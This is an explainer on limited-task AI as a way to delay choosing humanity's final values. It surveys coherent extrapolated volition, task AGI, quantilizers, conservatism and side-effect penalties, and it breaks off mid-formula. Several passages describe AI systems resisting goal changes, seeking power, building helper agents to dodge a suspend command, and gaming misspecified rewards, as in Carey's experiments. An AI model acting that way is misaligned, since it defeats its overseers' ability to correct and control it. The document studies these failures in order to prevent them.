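# Limited-task AI as a way to postpone the choice of humanity's final values

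## What does it mean to postpone the choice of final values?

Limited-task AI is a proposal that developers build the first very powerful AI systems to carry out bounded jobs, or only to predict and advise, and put off deciding what the long-run future should be for. The proposal comes out of the literature on superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of that literature is about which goal such a system should have. Supporters of limited-task AI doubt that anyone can answer this question well today and think nobody has to.

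In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it. From then on, the values its builders had given it would shape humanity's future. Those would have to be final values, meaning things people want for their own sake and that would settle what the long-run future should be like. The greatest possible happiness might be a final value. Curing malaria is not, since people want the cure for the sake of life and health.

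Any such goal that someone wrote down now could be wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out how recently Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asked whether people a few years later might see the present as barbaric too. He suggested they might be horrified that we keep chimpanzees in cages or send children to school. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, he argues that if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle.

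People also disagree about what the goal should be. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes several views. On a utilitarian view, AI should bring the greatest happiness to the largest number of sentient creatures. On a Kantian view, it should follow only principles that everyone could will as universal law. Other views start from human instructions or desires. Whoever picks one of these for a superintelligence imposes it on everybody else.

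People may get only one chance to choose final values. An AI that ranks outcomes by a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because a version of itself with a different goal would be worse at achieving the current one. A mistake would then lead to lock-in, where values are fixed so firmly that later people cannot change them.

### Writing the values in, or pointing at them

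The direct approach is to choose the best values available and program them into the AI anyway. Yudkowsky calls this the plan of the "Four Great Moral Principles", and complains that its proponents never ask what happens if they got the principles wrong. More formally, he supposes that everything people care about could be written as a sum, $U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + U_3(x) + \dots$, with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Programmers who write ten commandments give the AI, at best, rough copies of ten terms, $V_1$ to $V_{10}$. Wherever $V_1$ differs from $U_1$, the AI will do something people dislike. But the bigger loss is in $U_{11}$ through, say, $U_{245}$, which have no counterpart in the AI's goal. The AI would give up any amount of them for a small gain on the ten it has. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that takes away people's liberty to protect them from harm.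 The sum also understates the difficulty, since he does not think human minds run on utility functions.

Bostrom calls the alternative indirect normativity. People may not know what they truly want or what is morally right, so they would, in the words of *Superintelligence*, "delegate some of the cognitive work required for value selection to the superintelligence". The builders specify how to find the values but not the values themselves.

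Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known version. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition, the choice he would make if he knew the facts, is box B. CEV extends this idea to everyone alive. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

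CEV considers how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Yudkowsky's first draft of the rules required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so that a distant, wiser version of humanity could veto a plan more easily than it could order one. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave the matter open. For example, if nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a rogue machine but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI would prevent the deaths and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure rather than a permanent government. Its first use might be to replace itself with whatever people would prefer on reflection.

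Postponing the choice is attractive partly because people who disagree about values might still agree on the procedure for choosing them. The Arbital entry compares them to two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass. Neither would let the other program a number into an AI, and both would object to using the average. They could still accept an AI that weighs the evidence, each expecting it to confirm their own number.

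The builders must still decide whose wishes the procedure takes in, and Yudkowsky concedes that this starting point has a large effect on the human species even if people later vote it away. He would count every living person equally. A critic in the discussion below the Arbital entry listed alternatives, which were to weight people by their present influence, to give weight to everyone who has ever lived, or to give weight to the future generations who would have existed. Gabriel finds the same difficulty in methods that have an AI learn values from human behaviour, since someone must still decide whose behaviour counts and whether to leave out sociopaths.

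CEV also faces a more practical obstacle, since it requires an AI that acts on its own, with no time limit, on a self-referential goal. That goal uses notions such as "know more", which are hard to define and themselves depend on values. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky therefore judges CEV far too hard for a first attempt. He writes that the first AI "should probably be a Task AGI", and he recasts CEV as something people could agree in advance to try next, once the immediate danger has passed.

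### Building something that does not need the goal yet

That remark contains the third answer. If nobody can safely state the goal or delegate the search for it, developers might build a useful AI without doing either.

Bostrom sorts possible AI systems into four types, which are summarised in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on his book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world without further orders to bring about goals that may be very long-range. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is software that is not directed at a goal. Other writers use "tool AI" more loosely, for any AI that computes, predicts or advises and leaves every action to people. In that usage, an oracle is a tool AI that only answers questions. Bostrom thinks that each type could more or less imitate the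 others, that the line between genie and sovereign is fine, and that the types differ in their approach to keeping control.

The direct and indirect answers are both for a sovereign. The third concerns the other types of AI, especially the genie, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls a task-directed AGI, or task AI for short. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A task AI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a limited amount of effort and resources. If it is told to paint one car pink, it paints that car and stops, without trying to protect the paint from every conceivable threat or painting other cars.

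Yudkowsky expects such a system to be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during the work. Its builders can limit its powers to what the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing one job may also be simpler than describing everything of value, even if the job is as hard as curing cancer without killing the patients or causing other side effects (unrequested changes in the world). He still does not think the problem is easy, and estimates that it might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

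The same contrast appears in work on how an AI might learn what people want. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two projects. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, or to rebuild the right kind of civilisation if humanity disappeared. In narrow value learning, it learns the subgoals the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday, preferably without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a software bug without adding new ones. *What is narrow value learning?* uses *narrow* differently, to mean learning that produces the right behaviour within a limited domain, with no guarantee in unfamiliar situations. An AI that learned someone's short-term aims across every part of life would be narrow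 only in Christiano's sense.

Ambitious learning has to settle matters on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, or which creatures count morally. Christiano acknowledges the worry that narrow learning will fall short because people will eventually want plans far better than any they could make themselves. He replies that narrow learning may achieve more than it seems to. People's subgoals include "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and better understanding what they want, and an AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue those. It could help people avoid mistakes as they deliberate about their values, without knowing what they should conclude. People with good assistants could also make and carry out sophisticated plans one short-term step at a time.

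Gabriel makes a related distinction between minimalist and maximalist alignment. Minimalist alignment ties an AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, while maximalist alignment fits it to the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. In these terms, postponement means pursuing minimalist alignment first and leaving the maximalist question for later. Gabriel thinks people may ultimately have to go beyond the minimum, because a safe and reliable AI could still be far from what is best.

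Gabriel is also unsure about an assumption that makes the delay look harmless, the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment now and load in whatever values people like later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, which resembles moral theories that tell people to maximise something. Gabriel finds it less obvious how to make such a system respect rights, which are supposed to hold even when breaking them would raise the total. The methods engineers pick today could therefore narrow the range of values people can load later, and keeping that range wide may take deliberate design.

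### Three restrictions that can come apart

Writers on limited AI often have three restrictions in mind at once, but a system can be subject to one without the others.

The first restriction is on what the AI pursues. A bounded task has an end, while a goal like "make people happy" can always be pursued further. The second is on how the AI acts, including which powers it has, how hard it searches for a solution, and how much it may disturb along the way. A system could have a modest task and still use monstrous methods to carry it out. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a review of the book, reports a similar division between "motivation selection", which shapes what an AI is trying to do, and "capability control", which limits what it can do, whatever its goals. The third restriction is that people keep the decisions.

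Grace calls this last matter oversight and treats it as a separate scale from how strongly an AI is directed at goals. For example, an AI that held an ordinary office job and never took over anything would still count as a sovereign if it worked without orders. A program that read scientific papers all day and wrote readable books about them would have no supervisor and hardly any goal. Conversely, an oracle asked how humanity should govern itself for the next million years would leave every decision to people, even though the question is unbounded.

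A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct, redirect or shut it down. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* contrasts building an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop it with building one that people can stop. Corrigibility doesn't depend on the size of the AI's task. Below the Arbital entry on task AI, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated two meanings of letting people decide. Yudkowsky's genie gets its short-term objectives from people who actually state them. Christiano preferred a system that mostly predicts what people would say, because he thought asking them every time would take an enormous amount of human effort and add little safety. Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs to know far less about people to make a burrito with few side effects than to predict their judgments reliably.

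### From a limited AI to a choice

None of these restrictions says what the AI is for. The fullest statement of the plan they serve comes from MIRI (2017), in a strategy note that reasons backwards from a good long-run future. MIRI's staff thought they could say very little with confidence about what that future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a particular conception of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. So humanity needs a stable period in which to think. A stable period requires an end to the acute danger from AI, since people who make irreversible decisions under time pressure will make them badly. Ending the danger requires some new technology, and the likeliest way to get it soon enough is to have task AI do "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". Read forwards, and with the smaller steps folded together, the plan has four links:

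1. Limited AI. Developers build a powerful AI with no more ability than a few chosen jobs require. (MIRI's phrase was "minimal aligned AGI". A later note warned readers that "minimal" describes the system's capabilities and not the care that goes into aligning it.)
2. Safety. People use that AI to end the period in which someone could build a catastrophic one, perhaps through a single large deed, which this literature calls a pivotal act. The risk of permanent catastrophe falls and stays low.
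3. Reflection. Humanity takes the time it needs to work out what is worth aiming for, a stage that some philosophers call the long reflection.
4. Choice. Only then does anyone settle on final values and act on them irreversibly, possibly by building a sovereign after all.

MIRI called this its "mainline" route to success and acknowledged that there were less likely ones. It no longer works on the plan in the same way. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, and it has since turned to warning about the race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had lost confidence in the plan by the time of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he judges a sovereign running CEV to be out of reach for a first attempt and a corrigible AGI to be "less so", though still lethally unworkable. Others have kept the idea in new forms. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely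 than value aligned AGI* proposes an AI whose only goal is to follow a human's instructions, as a more workable alternative to a sovereign with human values.

Every form of the plan depends on four conditions. First, the limits must hold, so that a system given a bounded task does not pursue something larger or damage things its users never thought to mention. Second, the tasks that people can safely give such a system must together be enough to bring lasting safety. Many useful tasks would not achieve this. Third, competitors must not release a sovereign in the meantime, because a careful developer's restraint would then postpone nothing. Fourth, people must stay free to change their minds during the waiting period, and the extra time must lead them to better conclusions than they would reach today.

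## How would an AI be kept to a bounded task?

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can achieve completely while acting only in a limited area, for a limited period and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task in this sense, because it covers paperclips anywhere and at any future time, and an AI could always make more by working harder.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect a task AI to be easier to build than a sovereign, but each comes with a condition. Letting the AI ask users what they mean helps only if it detects that an instruction is ambiguous. Builders can limit its power to what the job requires only if they solve the safety problems this raises. A job ends only if extra effort on it does not keep raising the AI's score. One job may be easier to describe than everything people value, but users still have to think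 of jobs worth doing.

In a debate with Christiano below that entry, Yudkowsky thought it more than 50 percent likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a task AI. He also took seriously the possibility that almost all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its builders specify at all. A sovereign might then be only 1 percent harder to build, and postponing the choice of final values would save very little engineering.

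In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes testing whether people can ask an AI to paint every car on Earth pink and get pink cars and nothing else. To pass, the AI has to meet requirements that are not stated in the request. It must not paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car. It must not use white paint on the grounds that white is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. If it builds tiny machines to do the painting, they must stop when someone presses the AI's abort button.

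### Why a bounded goal is not enough

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, illustrates the difficulty with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director, treats the broom as a program. It searches through the actions open to it, predicts how well each would score, and takes one with a high expected score. The score looks harmless:

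$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

There is only one cauldron, and the broom gets no extra points for extra water. Arbital's version adds a 1pm deadline and counts the cauldron as full at 90 percent. The broom still floods the workshop, for two reasons.

One problem is that the broom's score leaves out nearly everything Mickey cares about. In his lecture slides, *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky writes out what a person's score might look like: 1 for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if it's funny, −1,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". In the transcript of the lecture, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he explains that these omissions might not matter much if the broom could only leave the cauldron full or empty, since both scores favour a full one. They matter once the broom has other options, such as pouring in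 bucket after bucket.

The other reason is that the broom maximises its *expected* score, which here is simply the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never reaches 1. The broom's camera might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Suppose the broom is 0.9990 sure of success and another bucket would make it 0.9999 sure. The bucket is worth 0.0009 to the broom and costs it nothing, so it pours. The next bucket will be worth less, but still more than nothing. For every plan there is another that takes more effort and scores a little better:

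$$E[U \mid \pi_1] < E[U \mid \pi_2] < E[U \mid \pi_3] < \dots$$

where each $\pi$ is a more laborious plan than the one before. A more capable broom would have more ways to go on. It might build other brooms to keep the cauldron full in case something happened to it. It would do this without any drive to survive or reproduce, simply because spare brooms raise the probability a little.

Soares describes what Mickey wanted in three informal phrases, each of which corresponds to a research problem. "Don't try too hard" corresponds to mild optimisation, meaning stopping at a good enough result instead of searching for the most extreme one. "Steer clear of absurd strategies" corresponds to conservatism. "Don't have large unanticipated consequences" corresponds to impact measures, formulas that penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires.

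### Charging for effort, or accepting a good enough plan

The simplest way to make the broom stop is to subtract a small penalty, say 0.001, from its score for each action. A bucket that raises the probability of a full cauldron from 0.9990 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009 to the expected score, which is less than the penalty, so the broom doesn't fetch it. The penalty also limits the total number of actions. A full cauldron is worth at most 1, so a plan with more than 1,000 actions would score worse than doing nothing.

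But someone has to define an action. If it is one movement of a motor, the broom may stop before the cauldron is full. If it is one command, a single action could start a factory. The broom can also avoid the penalty by delegating. Suppose its probability of success is 0.9980, and with one action it can build a second broom whose work carries no penalty, raising that probability to 0.9999. The gain of 0.0019 exceeds the 0.001 penalty for the action, so it builds the second broom, which then pours without limit. Penalizing the second broom's work as well would require a rule about which later events count as the first broom's actions.

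Someone must also set the size of the penalty for disturbance. A penalty that stops a broom at the right moment could stop a fire engine while the house is still burning, so the right size depends on how much people care about the result and how much they mind the disturbance.

Another approach is to stop maximising. The broom could accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carry it out and stop. This counts as a proper task on Arbital's definition, because the broom no longer ranks ever more laborious plans higher and higher. But the rule also permits harmful plans, since flooding the workshop has an expected score above 0.95, and so does filling the cauldron and destroying the world after 1pm. Yudkowsky notes that such a system might also rewrite itself as a maximiser, because a maximiser would clear the threshold too. He therefore wants mild optimisation to last, so that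 the AI does not approve of building something else that tries harder than it does.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a more precise form of mild optimisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Taylor's example of the danger is an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would cause one if that made the most money. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, written $\gamma$, which assigns each possible action a probability, such as how likely a human trader would be to take it. The AI ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from these in proportion to their original probabilities. With $q = 0.1$, it does something from the best tenth of what a human trader might do. With $q = 1$, it imitates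 the trader, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions the trader might conceivably take.

The gain in safety comes from a short piece of arithmetic. The actions that the AI keeps have a total probability of $q$ under the base distribution. To make their probabilities add up to 1 again, the AI divides each by $q$. It drops all the others. So if $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$,

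$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that an action does and that the AI's score ignores. It can be any function at all, as long as it is never negative. Then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the AI drew its actions from the base distribution. If a human trader has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one in 100,000 chance, even if every disastrous action is among the top tenth. A 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better at the task.

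The quantilizer is attractive for postponing the choice of final values because nobody has to write down $c$, so its builders don't need to know what they have left out. It will also seldom hand its work to a maximiser, however well that would score, if a person would almost never do so. This protection would weaken if people got used to handing their own work to maximising software.

But the bound is only as good as the base distribution, and a safe distribution may not contain a solution. Many ordinary human actions will fill a cauldron, but suppose only one human-like plan in a billion would cure some disease. For the AI to have a good chance of picking such a plan, $q$ would have to be around one billionth, and the bound would then allow a billion times the base risk. If that risk was one in a million, the bound on the probability of disaster would be 1,000, which rules out nothing. This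 is a serious weakness in the plan to buy time with task AI, because the plan needs the AI to do things people can't easily do themselves.

Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions. If a catastrophe takes six particular choices in a row, and a person would make each of them one time in ten, people would complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. But if the AI's score ranks the fatal choice highest at every step, a 0.1-quantilizer that decides one step at a time will keep only that choice each time and always complete the sequence. Choosing among whole plans would make the catastrophe at most ten times as likely as it is with people, but the AI would have to decide at the start how to respond to every contingency.

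Another problem arises when ordinary actions can turn out very well or very badly. If a trader's normal behaviour ruins the firm one time in twenty and makes its fortune one time in twenty, the average looks fine, but a tenfold increase in the risk of ruin would bring it to 50 percent. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact condition. He splits an AI's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. Quantilizers have a useful guarantee only if the implicit reward has an upper limit. Without one, huge hidden benefits can offset equally large harms in the human average, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. His theorems also assume that the demonstrations properly reflect anything the designer wants but has not written into the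 reward. A quantilizer therefore doesn't need a list of human values, but it does depend on human conduct, including its flaws.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. A car in a valley was meant to reach a finish line quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right. A hopping robot was meant to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play, with 901 runs for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

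Agents that simply maximised the reward cheated in all three tasks: the car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot fell over and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, even though pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. One likely reason is that the theorem assumes an exact quantilizer with full knowledge of the base distribution, whereas Carey's programs had only a sample of human play and learned to approximate the rest.

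### Staying close to known examples

Conservatism limits the kinds of result and method an AI will consider. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces it with a number puzzle in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a rule and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it lets in −1 and $9^{999}$, which are nothing like the examples. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower, and "all primes between 3 and 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but an AI that learned it could never produce anything new. A conservative concept stays fairly simple while letting in as little as possible.

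The practical version of the puzzle is to have an AI make a burrito that is safe to eat. An AI that has seen five burritos and five other objects might learn a rule that also accepts a poisoned burrito. Its trainers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the bad examples, but the AI might still accept one containing ricin, and if they added that too, it might accept one containing radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the trainers would not have to think of every poison. They would show the AI some good burritos, none of which happened to be poisonous, and the AI would stay close to those. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* drops the bad examples altogether. In that proposal, the AI has files with the position of every atom in some training burritos and must design similar ones for a nanofactory.

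The concept also has to be about burritos and not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look the same on camera as a safe one. In the comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, Christiano mentions a real case he heard about from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A system positioned a block so that its cameras showed the block in a slot when it was far away. As Christiano remembered it, the researchers fixed this by adding information about the position of the system's joints to its input.

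An AI can also be conservative about its methods, preferring ones that people already use. Asked for a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build microscopic machines to assemble one. If an unusual step had large advantages, the AI could point it out and let the user decide. This preference for familiar methods could catch mistakes that other safeguards miss. For example, an AI with a faulty impact measure might plan to take apart stars to make more cars and pink paint, but the plan could still be ruled out because it does not resemble anything people have done to paint a car.

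Familiar methods are not always good ones, however. Suppose an AI has to produce smiles. Without conservatism, it might cover everything within reach with molecule-sized smiley faces. A conservative AI would want smiles on real human heads, caused in ways that have caused smiles before. According to Arbital, heroin would qualify. A very powerful search might also find a rare dangerous item that fits even a narrow concept. Conservatism may also make an AI less useful. Christiano expects a conservative AI to be at a significant disadvantage to one that isn't. It will also have the fewest examples to work from where people most want help, on jobs that no one has done before.

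### Limits on knowledge and power

Builders could restrict what an AI can do or know, instead of shaping how it chooses. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* describes this as "don't run the search", rather than making sure the search returns the right answer. For example, an AI that never looks for ways to deceive its operators does not need a filter to remove deceptive plans.

Three designs on Arbital apply this idea to different parts of the system. A known-algorithm AI modifies itself very weakly or not at all, so that its builders still know roughly how it works. A "behaviorist genie" has a deep understanding of materials, perhaps enough to invent nanotechnology, but hardly models human minds, so it would presumably be bad at manipulating people. Epistemic exclusion would keep an AI from learning about one particular thing, whatever else it learned. For example, the AI might never learn, or try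 to learn, what is in someone's basement.

Limiting what an AI knows can make it worse at following instructions. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out orders well without good predictions about the person giving them, because he saw little hope of defining harm separately from what that person would call harmful. If he is right, a behaviorist genie, which avoids modeling minds in detail, lacks knowledge it needs to be careful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could avoid needless changes in general and report any large changes it expected.

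Yudkowsky also names two general obstacles. More power and intelligence help with almost any goal, including filling a cauldron, so an AI has reasons to acquire them at many points in its work. Its builders would have to remove those reasons at every point. Abilities are also hard to separate. A general AI does not have one module for thinking about cars and another for thinking about planes, so nobody can weaken its thinking about planes and leave its thinking about cars at full strength. The same problem arises with the basement, because a system that is good at reasoning in general could work out a lot about it from the electricity bill.

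### Bounding the parts as well as the whole

Even if the AI's overall goal is a proper task, its components may have goals that are not. For example, a component that manages the system's memory might try to make it as efficient as possible. There is always a bit more efficiency to gain, so this component, like the broom, would never finish. Soares warns that if builders cannot tell whether any component is behaving like this, it may not matter how safe the overall goal is.

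The bound also has to cover anything the AI sets going, including helpers and machines, or the AI could technically meet it while they continue the work. Soares imagines a broom filling a cauldron, whose goal changes to "be suspended" when someone presses a button. The broom could satisfy the technical definition of being suspended while another agent, which it had built earlier, keeps filling the cauldron.

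Training adds another difficulty, because developers do not write a trained system's goals directly. Soares compares training to evolution, which selected human brains only for genetic fitness. People ended up caring about love, beauty and good food, which used to correlate with fitness, and they now use birth control even though it reduces fitness. By the same reasoning, an AI trained only on bounded tasks could end up with an unbounded goal, and the difference might show only when it had new options.

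Training may leave an AI with preferences nobody intended. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy those that take few resources, so that the AI has no need to get around their control to do so. Similarly, almost anyone would lie or steal to eat if there was no other way, so stable societies try to make sure that people can get food by cooperating. The proposal depends on the unintended preferences being bounded. An AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of its future supply would always have a reason to do more to secure it, like the broom that is 0.9990 certain its task is done.

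Another line of work designs agents that don't maximise anything. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project called SatisfIA, whose agents' goals are constraints to meet, called aspirations. These constraints still have to rule out the flooded workshop, just as the 0.95 threshold had to.

Mild optimisation could make the other safeguards more reliable. Yudkowsky notes that an AI with an impact penalty might try as hard as it could to reduce its impact to zero, which could itself have strange results. He would prefer it to get the impact fairly low and then stop. A mild optimiser would also be less likely to exploit a flaw in the penalty or in a conservative concept, because it would not search for the most extreme plan they allow. In 2017 nobody knew how to combine these parts into a working design, even in theory. Soares said then that even with an arbitrarily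 large computer, he could not make a smarter-than-human AI that could put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

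## Can side effects be ruled out without knowing what people value?

Suppose someone tells a task AI to cure cancer without causing any important side effects. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the AI cannot obey the second part unless it knows a great deal about human values. If the cure raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 percent, probably nobody will mind. If it raises serotonin by 5 percent and the patient's mood changes markedly, most people would consider that important. The two increases are the same size and a biologist could describe them in the same terms, but the second matters more only because people care about their moods.

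Yudkowsky calls such a category value-laden, meaning that its boundary depends on what people care about. An AI could predict every effect of the cure correctly and still not know which ones to avoid. He makes the same point about the word "poison". An AI can learn from biology what vodka does to the body, but not whether vodka is a poison, because people who agree about the effects may still disagree about that.

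More examples may not solve the problem. Suppose programmers teach an AI to recognise people so that it will not harm them, but none of their examples is a brain frozen in the hope of reviving it later. By many physical measures, a frozen brain is more like a rock than like a living human, so a simple rule that fits the examples will probably classify it with the rocks. People who want to avoid harming thinking beings would want the AI to treat the brain as a person until someone showed otherwise, but the examples would not have taught the AI this reason for caution. Conservatism, which keeps an AI close to known examples, can keep poison out of a burrito, but it could make this mistake more likely because a narrow concept of a person would exclude the frozen brain.

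### Penalising every change

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI keep all its side effects small, not just the important ones, and ask its users about any that remain. He thinks that "any impact" may be easier to define than "bad impact", even though it covers more. Similarly, it takes less information to describe a library of every possible book than a library that holds one particular book. An AI that avoided changes in general would leave the patient's serotonin and the frozen brain alone without anyone having to list them.

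Yudkowsky also saw how this could go wrong. An AI might freeze everything within reach so nothing changed, alter people's brains so they never noticed what it had done, or cancel out the good effects of the task itself.

Counting changes won't work either. On the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan gives the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather all over the Earth a year later. That probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately sending a hurricane to a major city should. Any usable measure has to ignore an enormous number of differences. The best-known attempts do this by counting the options an action destroys.

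### Relative reachability

A team at DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward that an agent earns for its task. An agent here is a program that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. At each time step $t$ it receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $r$ is the reward for the task. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this distance counts.

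To define $d$, the team first defined how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under that rule. The discount $\gamma_r$ is a number above 0 and at most 1, which makes distant states count as less reachable. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over anything that depends on chance, and the maximum picks the best policy. If $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and $R(x;y)$ is simply the best available chance of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states:

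$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of possible states and the sum runs over all of them. The maximum with 0 means that losses count and gains do not.

A world of six squares is small enough to calculate by hand:

| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty |

The agent moves one square at a time, but not diagonally, and breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square. The direct route to the goal takes two steps, and the detour through the bottom row takes four. A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. The agent can be in any of the six squares if the vase is broken, but only in the five squares without the vase if it is intact, so there are 11 states.

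With $\gamma_r = 1$ and doing nothing as the baseline, the agent can reach all 11 states at the start but only six after breaking the vase, so $d_{RR} = 5/11$, or about 0.45. If reaching the goal adds 1 to the score and each step subtracts 0.1, the direct route scores 0.8 before the penalty. The penalty applies after both steps, since the vase stays broken, which leaves about $0.8 - 0.91\beta$. The detour makes no states unreachable and scores 0.6. The agent therefore takes the detour whenever $\beta$ is greater than 0.22, even though nobody has specified that vases matter.

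But both formulas would give the same result if the object were a dead leaf that crumbled underfoot, even though most people would want the agent to take the direct route over a leaf.

Relative reachability improves on an older measure, which depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. The older measure gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a grid where a box blocked the way to the goal, and the agent could not restore the exact starting position whichever way it pushed the box. With the older measure, the agent took the shortest route and wedged the box permanently in a corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to a place from which it could move it again, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

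### Attainable utility preservation

Reachability treats every state alike, and comparing all pairs of states quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) looks at goals instead. A factory robot that breaks a machine becomes worse at many jobs, probably including the one its designers wanted but failed to describe. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one. The paper calls this attainable utility preservation.

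The designers choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which can be random. For each of these, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as it could. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the method uses

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing),$$

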